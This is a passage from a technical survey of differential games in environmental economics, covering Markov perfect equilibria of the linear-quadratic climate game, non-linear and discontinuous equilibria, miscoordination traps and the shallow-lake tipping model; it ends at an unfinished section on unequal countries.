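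According to Engwerda, a game with N players has 2ᴺ − 1 linear equilibria when the state is sufficiently unstable. Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024), in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games*, derive conditions on the number of equilibria in games played in discrete periods, where the maximum is also 2ᴺ − 1. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, add discounting and give a method for finding all the equilibria. In their examples with seven players, the number ranges from 1 to the maximum of 127 and is largest when the players have similar costs. By their formula, a game between two identical players has more than one equilibrium only if the state would grow without intervention, and carbon in the basic model would not.

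Cavalagli and colleagues show that discounting also allows equilibria in which the state grows forever, but slowly enough for total costs to stay finite. In the climate game this cannot happen if every country is harmed, because all the slopes are positive and add to natural decay.

A linear equilibrium may not exist if countries gain from the stock. Suppose two identical countries receive a benefit sx²/2 instead of suffering damage. The equation for their common slope is 3p² + (ρ + 2δ)p + s = 0, which has no real root if s is greater than (ρ + 2δ)²/12. With the discount and decay rates of the running example, this limit is only 0.001875. Above it, the reward for accumulating carbon grows too fast for decay and discounting to offset. If some countries gain and others lose, Engwerda's results imply that at least one linear equilibrium exists.

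These results compare a player's rule only with other linear rules that keep the state stable. Engwerda calls this restriction essential, because in some games a player could do better by letting the state grow without limit. In the climate game, a country harmed by the stock would not do better this way, since its losses would be infinite, but a country that benefits from the stock might.

### Several stocks

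A model may need more than one stock, for example if pollution spreads only gradually from one region to another. Let x be a list of stocks that changes at the rate Ax + ΣBⱼaⱼ, where the matrix A describes decay and movement between the stocks and Bⱼ describes where country j's emissions go. Country i's damage is xᵀΓᵢx/2, and the quadratic part of its value function is −xᵀPᵢx/2, where Γᵢ and Pᵢ are symmetric matrices. Matching the quadratic terms gives

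PᵢĀ + ĀᵀPᵢ + Γᵢ − PᵢSᵢPᵢ − Σ(PᵢSⱼPⱼ + PⱼSⱼPᵢ) = 0,

where Ā is A with ρ/2 subtracted from each diagonal entry, Sⱼ = BⱼBⱼᵀ, and the sum is over the other countries. These are *coupled matrix Riccati equations*. With one stock they reduce to the equations for pᵢ above. With a final date, the matrices change over time, and *All-Against-One Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2019) gives the corresponding differential equations.

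The matrices contain six unknown numbers with two countries and two stocks, and 550 with ten of each. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán built a model of this kind, in which each region's average pollution is a separate stock. They solved it with formulas for two regions and numerically for more, as de Frutos and colleagues recount.

A two-region version of the running example illustrates what the extra stock changes. Each country emits into its own region and suffers damage only from the pollution there, and pollution moves from each region to the other at the rate k:

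dx₁/dt = a₁ − δx₁ + k(x₂ − x₁), and similarly for region 2.

We set γ to 0.18 so that damage is the same as in the one-stock model when pollution is evenly spread. Each country's emissions fall by P for every unit of pollution in its own region and by Q for every unit in the other.

| Rate of movement k | P | Q | Total steady-state stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.032 | 1.97 |
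| 1 | 0.146 | 0.085 | 3.68 |
| immediate mixing | 0.100 | 0.100 | 4.00 |

When pollution does not cross borders, each country bears all the damage it causes, so the total stock is the same as under full cooperation. Faster movement shifts more of the damage abroad and weakens each country's reaction to its own pollution, until the outcome matches the linear equilibrium with one common stock. The last row applies to carbon dioxide.

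Geography also affects where countries pollute. In *A dynamic theory of spatial externalities*, emissions net of clean-up increase towards a country's borders, because more of the harm from pollution there falls on its neighbours.

The result that there is exactly one linear equilibrium no longer applies with several stocks. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) constructs a game with infinitely many linear equilibria. It starts from a one-stock game with two solutions and makes two copies of it, using one solution for each copy. Since the copies are identical, one can rotate the pair of solutions through any angle in the plane of the two stocks, and each angle gives a different set of rules.

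Computing backwards from a distant final date may not lead to a stationary rule either. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, tried this on randomly generated discrete-time games. The rules always settled down when there was one state variable, but with several they sometimes cycled or kept changing without any pattern. In one game with three state variables and four players, they repeated every five periods. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that an exact cycle is itself an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. A modeller who solves a long climate game with several stocks should therefore check that the rules for the early periods have stopped changing before treating them as stationary.

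### Random shocks

Adding random shocks of constant size to the basic model hardly changes the solution. Suppose that the stock receives a random push at every moment, with a variance of σ² per year. The Bellman equation then has one more term, which is constant when V is quadratic:

ρV(x) = max { αa − a²/2 − γx²/2 + V′(x)[a + (N − 1)φ(x) − δx] } + σ²V″(x)/2,

and V″(x) = −p, so c falls by pσ²/(2ρ), while p, q and the rule stay the same.

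Shocks make each country worse off because damage is convex, so an unexpected rise in the stock adds more damage than an equal fall removes. The shocks do not affect the rule, because this loss is the same at every stock and no country can reduce it by emitting less. In the running example, c falls by σ².

Shocks that grow with the stock do change the rule. If their standard deviation is sx, the extra term is −s²px²/2, and the equation for the slope becomes

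(2N − 1)p² + (ρ + 2δ − s²)p − γ = 0.

This has the same effect on p as slower decay. With s = 0.2, the slope in the running example rises from 0.1 to about 0.106, because reducing the stock also reduces the shocks. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) gives the corresponding matrix equations for several stocks.

With a floor under emissions, even the result for constant shocks is only approximate, because a run of bad shocks can push the stock above 5, where the quadratic formula does not hold. If σ is 0.1, the stock varies around 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.14 and almost never passes 5. If σ is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the stock often passes 5 and the straight-line rule is no longer reliable.

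## Other Markov perfect equilibria of the same game

The linear rule 0.5 − 0.1x came from guessing that the value function is quadratic. That guess led to one solution of the Bellman equation, but there are infinitely many others, and some lead to far less carbon than the linear equilibrium. For more than thirty years, economists disagreed about whether the other solutions are equilibria.

### One equation and many curves

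Suppose that all N countries follow the same unknown rule φ(x). Wherever emissions are positive, each country's marginal benefit equals its shadow cost, so V′(x) = φ(x) − α. With this substitution the Bellman equation becomes

ρV(x) = αφ − φ²/2 − γx²/2 + (φ − α)(Nφ − δx).

Differentiating with respect to x and replacing V′ once more leaves an equation that contains only φ:

[(2N − 1)φ − (N − 1)α − δx]φ′ = (ρ + δ)(φ − α) + γx.

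This equation gives the slope of the rule at every combination of stock and emissions, but not its starting point. A game with a final date has a known value at that date, and we can work backwards from it. The infinite-horizon game has no such boundary condition, and de Zeeuw says this is why it has multiple solutions. We can choose any level of emissions at some stock, and the equation then determines a curve through that point.

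In the running example the equation is (3φ − 1 − 0.05x)φ′ = 0.1(φ − 1) + 0.045x, and its solutions satisfy

|φ − 0.5 + 0.1x|⁷ × |φ − 0.143 − 0.15x|⁸ = K

for some constant K. Setting K to zero gives two straight lines, which are the linear equilibrium and the rising line that belongs to the negative root for p. They cross at a stock of 1.43, where each country emits 0.357. The other curves bend around this crossing like hyperbolas. Those below both lines are arches, on which emissions first rise with the stock and then fall. Those above both lines fall first and then rise. To the left and right of the crossing, between the two lines, the curves run into the line φ = (1 + 0.05x)/3, where the factor in front of φ′ is zero. There they become vertical and turn back, so they specify two levels of emissions at some stocks and none at others.

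With a single country, the factor in front of φ′ is φ − δx, which is zero where emissions equal decay. A curve can then pass through a steady state with a finite slope only where the two lines cross, so the single country has only one solution. With two or more countries, many curves cross the steady-state line with a finite slope. Rowat points out that each country still has only one best response to a given rule of the others. There are many equilibria because many rules are best responses to themselves.

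Tsutsui and Mino found such a family of curves in 1990, in a game between two firms whose price adjusts slowly to their output. Dockner and Long applied the same method to pollution.

### A steady state near the cooperative one

The stock is steady where a curve meets the line φ = δx/N, which is 0.025x in the running example. If the curve crosses this line from above, the steady state is stable, because the countries emit more than nature removes at lower stocks and less at higher ones. An arch that rises well above the line crosses it a second time on the way down, at a stable steady state. Lower arches make this second crossing at lower stocks, until one arch only touches the line, at the lowest steady state that any of the smooth curves can support.

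At the point of contact, φ = δx/N and φ′ = δ/N. Substituting both into the differential equation gives

(N − 1)(δ/N)(δx/N − α) = (ρ + δ)(δx/N − α) + γx,

and solving for the stock gives

x = Nα(Nρ + δ) / (N²γ + δ(Nρ + δ)).

This is the formula for the cooperative steady state with Nρ in place of ρ. Two countries can therefore support the stock they would choose jointly if they discounted the future at twice the actual rate. In the running example, this stock is 0.3/0.1875 = 1.6, compared with 1.08 under cooperation and 4 in the linear equilibrium. As ρ approaches zero, so does Nρ, and the two formulas converge to the same stock.

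The result is better than in the linear equilibrium because the tangent curve slopes upwards where it meets the line. If country 1 adds a unit of carbon, country 2 emits 0.025 more a year, whereas under the linear rule it would emit 0.1 less. The effective rate at which country 1 discounts the damage from its own carbon is then 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075, compared with 0.2 under the linear rule and the 0.05 that corresponds to cooperation.

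Dockner and Long proved for two countries that smooth rules can support any stock between this lower limit and the business-as-usual level (1.6 to 40 in the example). They concluded that sufficiently patient governments could use non-linear rules instead of coordinated policy, without trigger strategies.

How patient the governments must be depends on their number, because the formula contains Nρ. In the five-country calibration of Jaakkola and Wagener, Nρ is 7.5 per cent, and the tangent curve gives a steady state of about 3.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. This is only slightly below the 3.7 trillion of the linear equilibrium and far above the 1.0 trillion that cooperation would give.

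### Where the curves end

A Markov perfect equilibrium needs a rule for every stock, which the tangent curve does not provide. In the running example, the curve gives positive emissions only for stocks between 0.72 and 3.65. It does not specify what country 2 does if country 1 emits enough to push the stock above 3.65 or lets it fall below 0.72. Tsutsui and Mino compared strategies only within the range that each curve covers. Rowat objects that this excludes comparisons that a Nash equilibrium requires, because a country must also prefer its rule to plans that take the stock outside that range.

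Setting emissions to zero outside the range solves the problem at high stocks, where carbon does so much damage that no country wants to emit, but not at low stocks. If neither country emits when the stock is below 0.72, the shadow cost is γx/(ρ + 2δ), or 0.3x, which is at most 0.22. The first unit of emissions is worth 1, so each country would want to emit.

Even within its range, the tangent curve leads to 1.6 only from above. It touches the steady-state line from below, so on both sides of 1.6 countries that follow it emit less than nature removes. A stock of 2 therefore falls towards 1.6, while a stock of 1.5 falls further below it. In *A note on cooperative versus non-cooperative strategies in international pollution control*, Casino and Rubio (2002) conclude that Dockner and Long's result requires an initial stock above the efficient one, so that the world reduces the stock to reach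 its target. Climate policy has mostly faced the opposite case, in which the stock begins low and rises.

Rowat looked for continuous rules that cover every stock. In the two-country model they include the linear equilibrium and all arches that start at or above zero emissions in a clean atmosphere, with emissions set to zero beyond the point where the arch comes down. Such arches exist if the rising line is not negative at zero stock. For the basic model with two countries and a small but positive discount rate, this condition amounts to

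γ ≥ (ρ + δ)(2ρ + δ).

In the running example the right-hand side is 0.015, so γ = 0.045 satisfies the condition. The condition would fail at discount rates above about 11 per cent. A lower discount rate makes it easier to meet, but even at a discount rate of zero there are no such equilibria if γ is smaller than δ².

These equilibria improve payoffs more than they reduce the final stock. Starting from a clean atmosphere, a rule with initial emissions of 0.05 leads to a steady-state stock of 3.56 and a payoff of −0.93, compared with 4 and −2.5 under the linear rule. Countries gain mainly because the stock takes longer to build up. Under the lowest arch-shaped rule, which starts at zero emissions, neither country ever emits in a clean atmosphere and each receives zero, but if either deviates and emits even slightly, the stock gradually rises to 3.11.

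At the other extreme, countries follow the rising line up to a stock of 1.43 and the falling line above that. This rule is an equilibrium, although the rising line alone is not. Starting from a clean atmosphere, the rule yields −2.24. Rowat first reported it.

All the curved equilibria in this family depend on the floor on emissions. Rowat shows that they disappear as the floor is lowered without limit, which would let countries remove any amount of carbon from the air. Bressan and Nguyen find that linear-quadratic games with one state variable generally have either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many.

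With Jaakkola and Wagener's parameters, Rowat's condition fails and the linear equilibrium is the only continuous one. By 2024, Pierre Bernhard was arguing that nobody had found a non-linear Markov perfect equilibrium of the infinite-horizon linear-quadratic game. According to Jaakkola and Wagener, one of his criticisms is that a rule undefined at some stock levels cannot be a best reply, because the payoffs from some deviations are undefined.

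### Payoffs when a rule jumps

Another way to complete the tangent curve is to let emissions jump at some stock levels. The differential equation for the stock may then have no solution, and without a path for the stock there are no payoffs to compare. Many authors therefore allowed only continuous emission rules, but the best reply to a continuous rule may jump. Others allowed jumps but excluded combinations of rules that produce no well-defined path. Jaakkola and Wagener agree with Bernhard that a game with this exclusion is not a proper non-cooperative game, because the rules open to one country depend on what the others choose at the same time.

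Suppose that in the running example each country emits 0.5 when the stock is below 4 and nothing when it is above 4. The stock then rises at about 0.8 a year just below 4 and falls at about 0.2 a year just above it. Once the stock reaches 4 it cannot leave, but neither level of emissions would keep it there.

Jaakkola and Wagener use a solution concept from the mathematician Aleksei Filippov. If the countries reacted with a slight delay, the stock would move up and down in a narrow band around 4. It would rise four times as fast as it fell, so the countries would spend 20 per cent of the time emitting 0.5 each and 80 per cent emitting nothing. As the band shrinks, the stock stays at 4 and average emissions are 0.1 each, which exactly offsets decay. Each country's payoff is the average of its payoffs on the two sides of 4, with the same weights. Its benefit is therefore 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075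 a year, less than the 0.095 it would get from emitting 0.1 steadily.

With this definition, every combination of rules with finitely many jumps has a payoff, and each country can choose its rule freely. The weighted payoff is essential to the definition. In *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, an earlier version of their work, Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) criticise a 2018 paper that used Filippov's paths without adjusting the payoffs. Countries could gain by departing from many of the equilibria that paper proposed.

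The two countries in the example are not in equilibrium, because each could gain by emitting more. If country 1 always emitted 0.2 a year, country 2, following its rule, would cut its own emissions to zero, which would keep the stock at 4. Country 1's benefit would then rise from 0.075 to 0.18 with no increase in the damage it suffers.

For symmetric games in which the stock harms everyone, Jaakkola and Wagener give a set of conditions that a rule must satisfy to be an equilibrium and that, outside a negligible set of exceptional cases, are also sufficient. In plain words:

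- Between jumps, the rule follows the differential equation for φ, or stays at a limit on emissions that the country would like to exceed.
- A country's payoff never rises with the stock.
- The payoff may drop suddenly at some stock only if no single country could bring the stock back down from the worse side.
- At a jump, each country gets at least as much as it could by holding the stock there forever.
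- The rule never drives the stock towards a jump from both sides.

If the payoff is continuous, a jump must also connect two levels of emissions that give the same value of V. The equation for ρV is quadratic in φ, so there are at most two such levels at any stock. In the running example they add up to 2(1 + 0.05x)/3. The higher level of emissions corresponds to the lower shadow cost.

These conditions are local, which makes it fairly easy to build equilibria from pieces of the curves. For their climate model, Jaakkola and Wagener map all combinations of stock and emissions that can belong to a symmetric equilibrium with continuous payoffs and finitely many jumps. They exclude curves on which the countries emit nothing over a range of low stocks starting from clean air, curves on which they emit α when the stock is high, and curves that give lower payoffs than the linear equilibrium. Every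 remaining point lies on some equilibrium rule with at most two jumps. In the running example, the continuous arches described above pass only through points on this map.

### A threat that depends only on the stock

In the running example, the best equilibrium starting from a clean atmosphere has a single jump. Each country emits between 0.67 and 0.69 a year until the stock reaches 0.905, which takes about eight months. Each then cuts its emissions to 0.023 a year, which together offset decay and keep the stock at 0.905.

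They keep emissions this low because the rule would have each country emit more if the stock rose. Just above 0.905, the rule follows an arch with a slope of 0.058, so extra carbon leads to further accumulation until the stock settles at 2.28. The effective discount rate at 0.905 is 0.1 − 0.058 = 0.042, which gives a shadow cost of 0.041/0.042, or about 0.98. If country 2's emissions were fixed, country 1's shadow cost at this stock would be only 0.41, and it would emit much more.

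Suppose country 1 nevertheless emits at a rate of 1 for a tenth of a year. It gains about 0.05, but the stock rises to 1.0 and the country's payoff from then on falls by about 0.09. Country 2 doesn't need to know who emitted the carbon, and would respond in the same way if it came from a forest fire. Country 1 could bring the stock back to 0.905 by emitting less for a while, but it would have to give up more than it gained.

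Before the cut, the incentives are almost the reverse, because extra emissions bring forward the date when both countries cut back, and the earlier cut offsets much of the harm. Just below 0.905 the shadow cost is therefore only 0.33, so the countries emit much more than they would under cooperation and reach a good stock too fast.

| Running example, starting from clean air | Stock settles at | Each country's payoff |
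|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Heavy emissions, then a cut at 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| Heavy emissions, then a cut at 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Heavy emissions, then a cut at 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Continuous curved rule starting at 0.05 | 3.56 | −0.93 |
| Linear equilibrium | 4 | −2.5 |

The equilibrium in the third row holds the stock at exactly the cooperative level, and its payoff is 0.12 below the cooperative payoff only because the countries emit too much on the way there. The equilibrium in the fourth row uses the tangent curve above 1.6 and a jump at 1.6, so the stock can reach Dockner and Long's steady state from below as well as from above.

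Jaakkola and Wagener credit the first threats of this kind to Fudenberg and Tirole, who in 1983 studied firms that could not reverse their investments. In 1993, Dutta and Sundaram used similar strategies in a discrete-time game over a shared resource, where a country cannot undo a deviation before the others react. In the climate model, each country could undo a small deviation at once but prefers not to. Sorger came closest to the new result in 1998, with a family of equilibria for a resource game, each with one jump.

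### The linear equilibrium is the worst of the continuous-value ones

Jaakkola and Wagener prove that, if the payoff is continuous in the stock, no symmetric equilibrium gives a country a lower payoff than the linear equilibrium does, whatever the initial stock. Their proof uses the stock at which the two straight lines cross. At that stock, the linear rule gives the lowest payoff compatible with the Bellman equation, which is −3.32 in the running example.

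Suppose another equilibrium gave a lower payoff than the linear one at some stock below the crossing. By the equation for ρV, its emissions there would be lower than under the linear rule, so its shadow cost would be higher. Its payoff would then fall faster as the stock rises and would still be below the linear payoff at the crossing, which is impossible because the two payoffs are equal there. A similar argument applies at stocks above the crossing.

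The calibration shows how much this matters with less extreme numbers than the running example's, starting from a stock of 0.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. The best equilibrium for each starting stock achieves between 80 and 100 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation over business as usual, while the linear equilibrium achieves a little over half.

In the best equilibrium, the stock grows from 0.5 trillion to 0.61 trillion tonnes over 13 years. Each of the five powers then cuts its emissions by more than 90 per cent, from about 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year (implied by the jump condition) to 0.12 billion. Under the linear rule, emissions are lower at first and decline gradually, but the stock eventually reaches 3.7 trillion tonnes.

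In a similar equilibrium that Jaakkola and Wagener describe, the stock stabilises at 0.6 trillion tonnes. If it rises above that level, all the powers emit slightly more. At 0.65 trillion tonnes their emissions jump, and the stock rises towards 3.7 trillion.

No single rule is best from every starting point. In the running example, the best equilibrium from a stock below 0.905 is the one with a cut at 0.905. From a stock between 0.905 and 1.6, it is best to hold the stock constant, and from a higher stock, to follow the tangent curve down to 1.6. A rule cannot hold the stock constant at every point in a range, because the steady-state line does not satisfy the differential equation for φ. However, Jaakkola and Wagener cite an earlier result that rules with more and more jumps can come arbitrarily close to the best payoff at all stocks.

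### Coordination traps

In other equilibria, each country's payoff drops suddenly at some stock. In the running example, suppose both countries follow the tangent curve for stocks from 1.6 to 3. Just below 3, they emit 0.03 each, the stock declines to 1.6, and each country's payoff is −1.7. Just above 3, they follow a different curve, on which each country starts by emitting 0.3 and emits less as the stock rises to 4.3. Each country's payoff just above 3 is then −5.25, lower than the −4.45 it gets in the linear equilibrium at the same stock.

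When the stock is just above 3, each country would prefer it to be just below 3, but neither can bring it there alone. If one country emitted nothing, the other would still add 0.3 a year, while natural processes would remove only 0.15. Since the stock will rise in any case, each country's best reply is to emit as well. Both would gain if they cut their emissions together and brought the stock below 3.

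Jaakkola and Wagener call these equilibria miscoordination traps. A trap requires the stock to be so high, and the other countries' emissions so heavy, that one country's restraint cannot change whether the stock rises or falls. This is the third condition for a trap, and it is easier to satisfy when there are many small countries. The theorem about the linear equilibrium does not cover traps, because the payoff is not continuous.

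### What a treaty could choose

When a game has many equilibria, a treaty can select one of them. Once the countries expect each other to follow the selected rule, none gains by departing from it, so the treaty doesn't need the outside enforcement that a better outcome would require in a prisoners' dilemma. Jaakkola and Wagener attribute this view of negotiations to Dockner and Long, and argue that coordinating on a good equilibrium may matter more than bargaining over shares of a small surplus.

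Such a treaty would specify a target stock, a deep cut when the stock reaches it, and what happens if the stock goes higher. Jaakkola and Wagener infer that radical policies may give countries better incentives than gradual ones.

As Dockner and Long pointed out in 1991, the existence of multiple equilibria does not justify leaving governments to act independently. Governments would have to settle on the same rule, and the model does not explain how they would do so. It also assumes complete information and identical countries.

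Jaakkola and Wagener fully describe only symmetric equilibria with a single stock. Identical countries that follow the same rule rank all equilibria in the same order, but real countries differ in damage and wealth, so they would disagree about which equilibrium is best.

Modelling only one stock also makes the abrupt cut look easier than it would be. Power stations and vehicles last for decades, and retiring them all quickly would be expensive. A model with such costs needs more state variables, such as each country's current rate of emissions, and the theory does not yet cover them. Jaakkola and Wagener expect countries could still coordinate on sudden changes in how fast they reduce emissions. They also conjecture that their equilibria survive small random shocks, but have not proved it.

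Small shocks are a particular concern because the good steady states are unstable from above. In the running example, if a shock lifts the stock slightly above 0.905, the gap doubles about every ten years at first, even though no country has deviated. The rule depends only on the stock, so countries following it cannot forgive accidents without also forgiving deliberate deviations.

Countries that can meet again would be tempted to forgive both. Suppose that country 1 emits at a rate of 1 for a tenth of a year and raises the stock to 1.0. If both countries carry out the threat, each has a payoff of about −0.01 from then on. Both would prefer to agree on another equilibrium that holds the stock at 1.0 and gives each of them 0.04.

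But if country 1 expects this forgiveness, it does better by deviating, getting 0.09 in total instead of 0.08 from keeping to the original agreement. An equilibrium is *renegotiation-proof* if the countries never want to replace it jointly in this way. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that each of their equilibria fails this test from some initial stocks.

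## Climate games without a quadratic solution

If carbon sinks weaken as the stock grows, or damage rises very steeply beyond some temperature, the Bellman equation contains terms that no quadratic value function can match. Economists either solve the equation numerically or look for a different model structure that still gives exact formulas. Numerical work is easiest with one stock and identical players, and the best-studied example of this kind is a model of a lake.

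### A lake that can tip

Rain washes fertiliser from farms into shallow lakes, where the phosphorus in it feeds algae. As the algae multiply they block the light, plants on the bottom die, and phosphorus that had accumulated in plants and sediment returns to the water. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, which became a journal article in 2003, describe this process with the equation

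dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1).

Here x is the phosphorus in the algae, a is the total inflow from everyone who uses the lake, and b is the rate of natural removal. The last term is the release from inside the lake. It is close to zero in clear water, climbs steeply at intermediate stocks and levels off at 1. The variables, including time, are in scaled units. The climate has similar feedbacks. For example, warming makes more water evaporate from the oceans, and the vapour traps more heat.

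Suppose the inflow is constant. If b is above about 0.65, each inflow leads to a single steady state, and the lake responds smoothly to more fertiliser. If b is between 0.5 and 0.65, some inflows can sustain either a clear or a murky lake, depending on the lake's past. If b is 0.5 or less, a lake that has turned murky stays murky even if the inflow stops.

Mäler and colleagues use b = 0.6. As the inflow slowly rises, the stock rises with it, reaching 0.408 at an inflow of 0.102. Any further increase tips the lake, and the stock climbs to about 1.02. To clear the lake, the users then have to cut the inflow to about 0.090, not just back to 0.102. Once the lake clears, they can raise the inflow again.

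In the game, each of n communities chooses its own inflow aᵢ and receives a payoff of ln aᵢ − cx² at each moment. The logarithm is the benefit from farming, and c is the weight on clean water. If c is low enough, a murky lake is the best outcome even for communities that cooperate. In the version where the lake adjusts instantly, the threshold for c is about 0.36. Mäler and colleagues use a discount rate of 0.03 and set c = 1, which makes a clear lake optimal.

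The table below gives the steady states with two users. Its Markov perfect equilibrium comes from a later paper, *Feedback Nash equilibria for non-linear differential games in pollution control*, by Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues (2008).

| Two users | Phosphorus | Total inflow | Each user's payoff per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 0.353 | 0.101 | −3.11 |
| Best Markov perfect equilibrium | 0.38 | 0.102 | −3.12 |
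| Open loop, clear lake | 0.393 | 0.102 | −3.13 |
| Open loop, murky lake | 1.58 | 0.235 | −4.65 |

The payoffs are negative because the inflows are well below 1. In the clear open-loop steady state, the lake is very close to the tipping point of 0.408, and a permanent increase in the inflow of less than 0.1 per cent would tip it. The murky steady state is so much worse that a user of the clear lake would have to give up 78 per cent of its inflow to be equally badly off.

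### Why a polluted lake stays polluted

Incentives, as well as slow physical recovery, keep the users in the murky state. An extra unit of phosphorus disappears at the rate b minus the slope of the release term, because more phosphorus causes more release. In the clear open-loop steady state, this net rate is only 0.01, so the extra unit persists for a very long time. It adds 0.79 to the damage at each moment, so its shadow cost to a user is 0.79/(0.03 + 0.01), or about 19.6.

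In the murky steady state, the extra unit adds 3.17 to the damage, four times as much as in the clear one. But the release has almost levelled off, so the net removal rate is 0.34 and the shadow cost is only 3.17/(0.03 + 0.34), or about 8.5. The shadow cost of pollution is therefore lower in a murky lake than in a clear one, and each user puts in more than twice as much. With quadratic damage and constant decay, a dirtier atmosphere always leads to lower emissions under the linear rule.

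Mäler and colleagues prove that a threshold divides the starting stocks. The open-loop equilibrium they select leads to the clear lake from stocks below the threshold and to the murky one from stocks above it. Such a threshold is called a *Skiba point*, after an economist who found one in a growth model. The proof uses the fact that, in this game, the open-loop equilibrium of n users is the same as the optimal plan of a single manager who gives damage a weight of c/n instead of c. The two paths can therefore be compared by that manager's payoffs.

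A tax can correct the incentives, but the ideal tax changes continually with the state of the lake, which would be hard to administer. Mäler and colleagues therefore examine a constant tax on inflows, set so that the cooperative steady state is also an open-loop steady state. With two communities, this tax leads the lake to the cooperative steady state even if it starts out murky. With 100 communities, a second stable steady state appears at a stock of about 1.0, and a lake that starts out murky may end up there.

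### The best smooth equilibrium of the lake game

Mäler and colleagues did not find a Markov perfect equilibrium. They expected such an equilibrium to be more polluted than the open-loop equilibrium because users would cut their inflows when the stock rose, as countries do under the linear rule in the climate game. Kossioris and colleagues later computed a family of equilibria and found that the best one can be cleaner.

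Their method is the one that produces the curved rules in the linear-quadratic game. Let g(x) = bx − x²/(x² + 1) be the total inflow that keeps the stock constant at x. If every user follows the rule h(x), eliminating the value function from the Bellman equation leaves

[g(x) − h]h′ = [ρ + g′(x) − 2cxh]h.

This is an Abel equation, and Kossioris and colleagues had to solve it numerically. They chose a steady state, where h must equal g(x)/n, and traced the rule from there in both directions. Repeating this for many steady states gave a family of candidate rules. The lowest steady state that users can approach from above belongs to the rule that touches the steady-state line without crossing it, as in the climate game.

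That point satisfies the condition for the cooperative steady state with nρ in place of ρ, by the same substitution as in the climate game. This holds for any smooth state equation and any concave benefit, so Dockner and Long's result for quadratic games is a special case. The computed figures agree, since two users who discount at 1 per cent can hold the lake at 0.344, which is also the cooperative stock at a discount rate of 2 per cent.

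With three users, however, the best Markov perfect equilibrium has a steady state of 0.417, slightly above the open-loop value of 0.412. Both lie beyond the tipping point, where extra phosphorus grows instead of disappearing, so g′ is negative. A rule that touches the steady-state line there must slope downwards. Each user then expects the others to offset part of its pollution, as under the linear rule in the climate game, and pollutes more. If the users instead kept their inflows fixed at the open-loop steady state, any accidental rise in phosphorus above 0.412 would keep growing.

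### Payoffs on the way to a clear lake

In the best Markov perfect equilibrium for two users, the stock in a murky lake falls back to 0.38, whereas with open-loop strategies the lake stays murky. The stock takes almost 50 units of time to fall from 1.58 to 0.5, compared with about 18 under cooperation, because each user still puts in more. At a stock of 0.8, each puts in 0.035, compared with 0.021 under cooperation.

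Payoffs can therefore differ greatly even when steady states are similar. The loss relative to cooperation is equivalent to a user giving up about 0.4 per cent of its inflow forever if the lake's stock starts at 0.38, and about 13 per cent if it starts at 1.58. Kossioris and colleagues conclude that even the best Markov perfect equilibrium is generally worth much less than cooperation, and less than the open-loop equilibrium, although the differences are small for starting stocks between 0.19 and 0.46.

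The comparison with the open-loop equilibrium reverses when the lake starts in the murky steady state, at 1.58. Solving the equation for the best rule from this starting point gives each user a total payoff of about −131, compared with −126 under cooperation and −155 in the open-loop equilibrium, where the lake stays at 1.58. Users who can react to the stock do much better here because their reactions support a recovery that open-loop users have no incentive to begin.

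If the lake starts clear, with a stock between 0.17 and 0.38, the best rule begins almost on the steady-state line and lets the stock rise very slowly towards a level above 0.38. But once the stock has risen a little, another rule of the same family gives everybody a higher payoff, so the original rule is not renegotiation-proof. If the users kept replacing the rule, the stock would rise slowly to about 0.38 and stay there.

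These equilibria are numerical results from a search that covers only smooth rules and starting stocks above 0.17. Kossioris and colleagues do not prove that each rule is a best reply to itself from every possible stock. They expect rules with jumps to exist, which Jaakkola and Wagener's later theory allows. There is a proof that the Skiba point exists, but it concerns open-loop plans.

### A separate game for each date

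Exact solutions are still possible when the stocks enter both the state equation and the payoffs linearly, even if the effects of the players' actions are complicated. Linear damage in the basic model is the simplest case. The *integral transformation method* of Boucekkine and colleagues extends this case to any number of stocks, parameters that change over time and non-quadratic benefits.

Let x be a list of stocks and u the list of all players' actions. If the parameters are constant, the method requires that

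dx/dt = Ax + F(u)

and that player i's payoff at each moment is Hᵢ(u) − kᵢ·x. The matrix A describes how the stocks decay and flow into one another, and kᵢ lists the damage that a unit of each stock does to player i. The functions F and Hᵢ can have almost any form.

As in the basic model with linear damage, Boucekkine and colleagues count all the damage that an emission will ever do at the date it occurs. This gives every stock a fixed price for player i,

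Bᵢ = ∫ e^(−ρs) e^(Aᵀs) kᵢ ds, taken from now to infinity,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The player's total payoff becomes

Jᵢ = −Bᵢ·x₀ + ∫ e^(−ρt) [Hᵢ(u) − Bᵢ·F(u)] dt.

At each date, the players therefore face a static game in which player i maximises the expression in brackets, taking the others' actions as given. If these static games have equilibria, those equilibria together form an open-loop equilibrium of the dynamic game, subject to technical conditions. The proof does not require concave payoffs, and it replaces a system of linked Bellman equations with one static game for each date.

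In the climate application, a fraction of each emission stays in the air permanently, another part leaves at once, and the rest decays slowly. The discount and decay rates in the running example are both 0.05, so a permanent unit costs 1/0.05 = 20 times the damage it does in a year, and a decaying unit costs 1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 10 times. If a fifth of emissions were permanent and the rest decayed slowly, the price of a unit of emissions would be 12 times its yearly damage. Φ denotes the ratio of this price to yearly damage.

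The resulting equilibrium is Markov perfect in a rather empty sense, because the players' actions may change with the date but never respond to the stock. Boucekkine and colleagues call the corresponding Markov strategies degenerate. As in the basic model with linear damage, these strategies remain an equilibrium after an unexpected change in the stock, unless the stock is subject to a limit, such as a ceiling on carbon in the air. The actions available to players then depend on how far the stock is below the limit. The method also cannot solve the lake game, where the release of phosphorus is not linear in the stock.

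### Unequal countries

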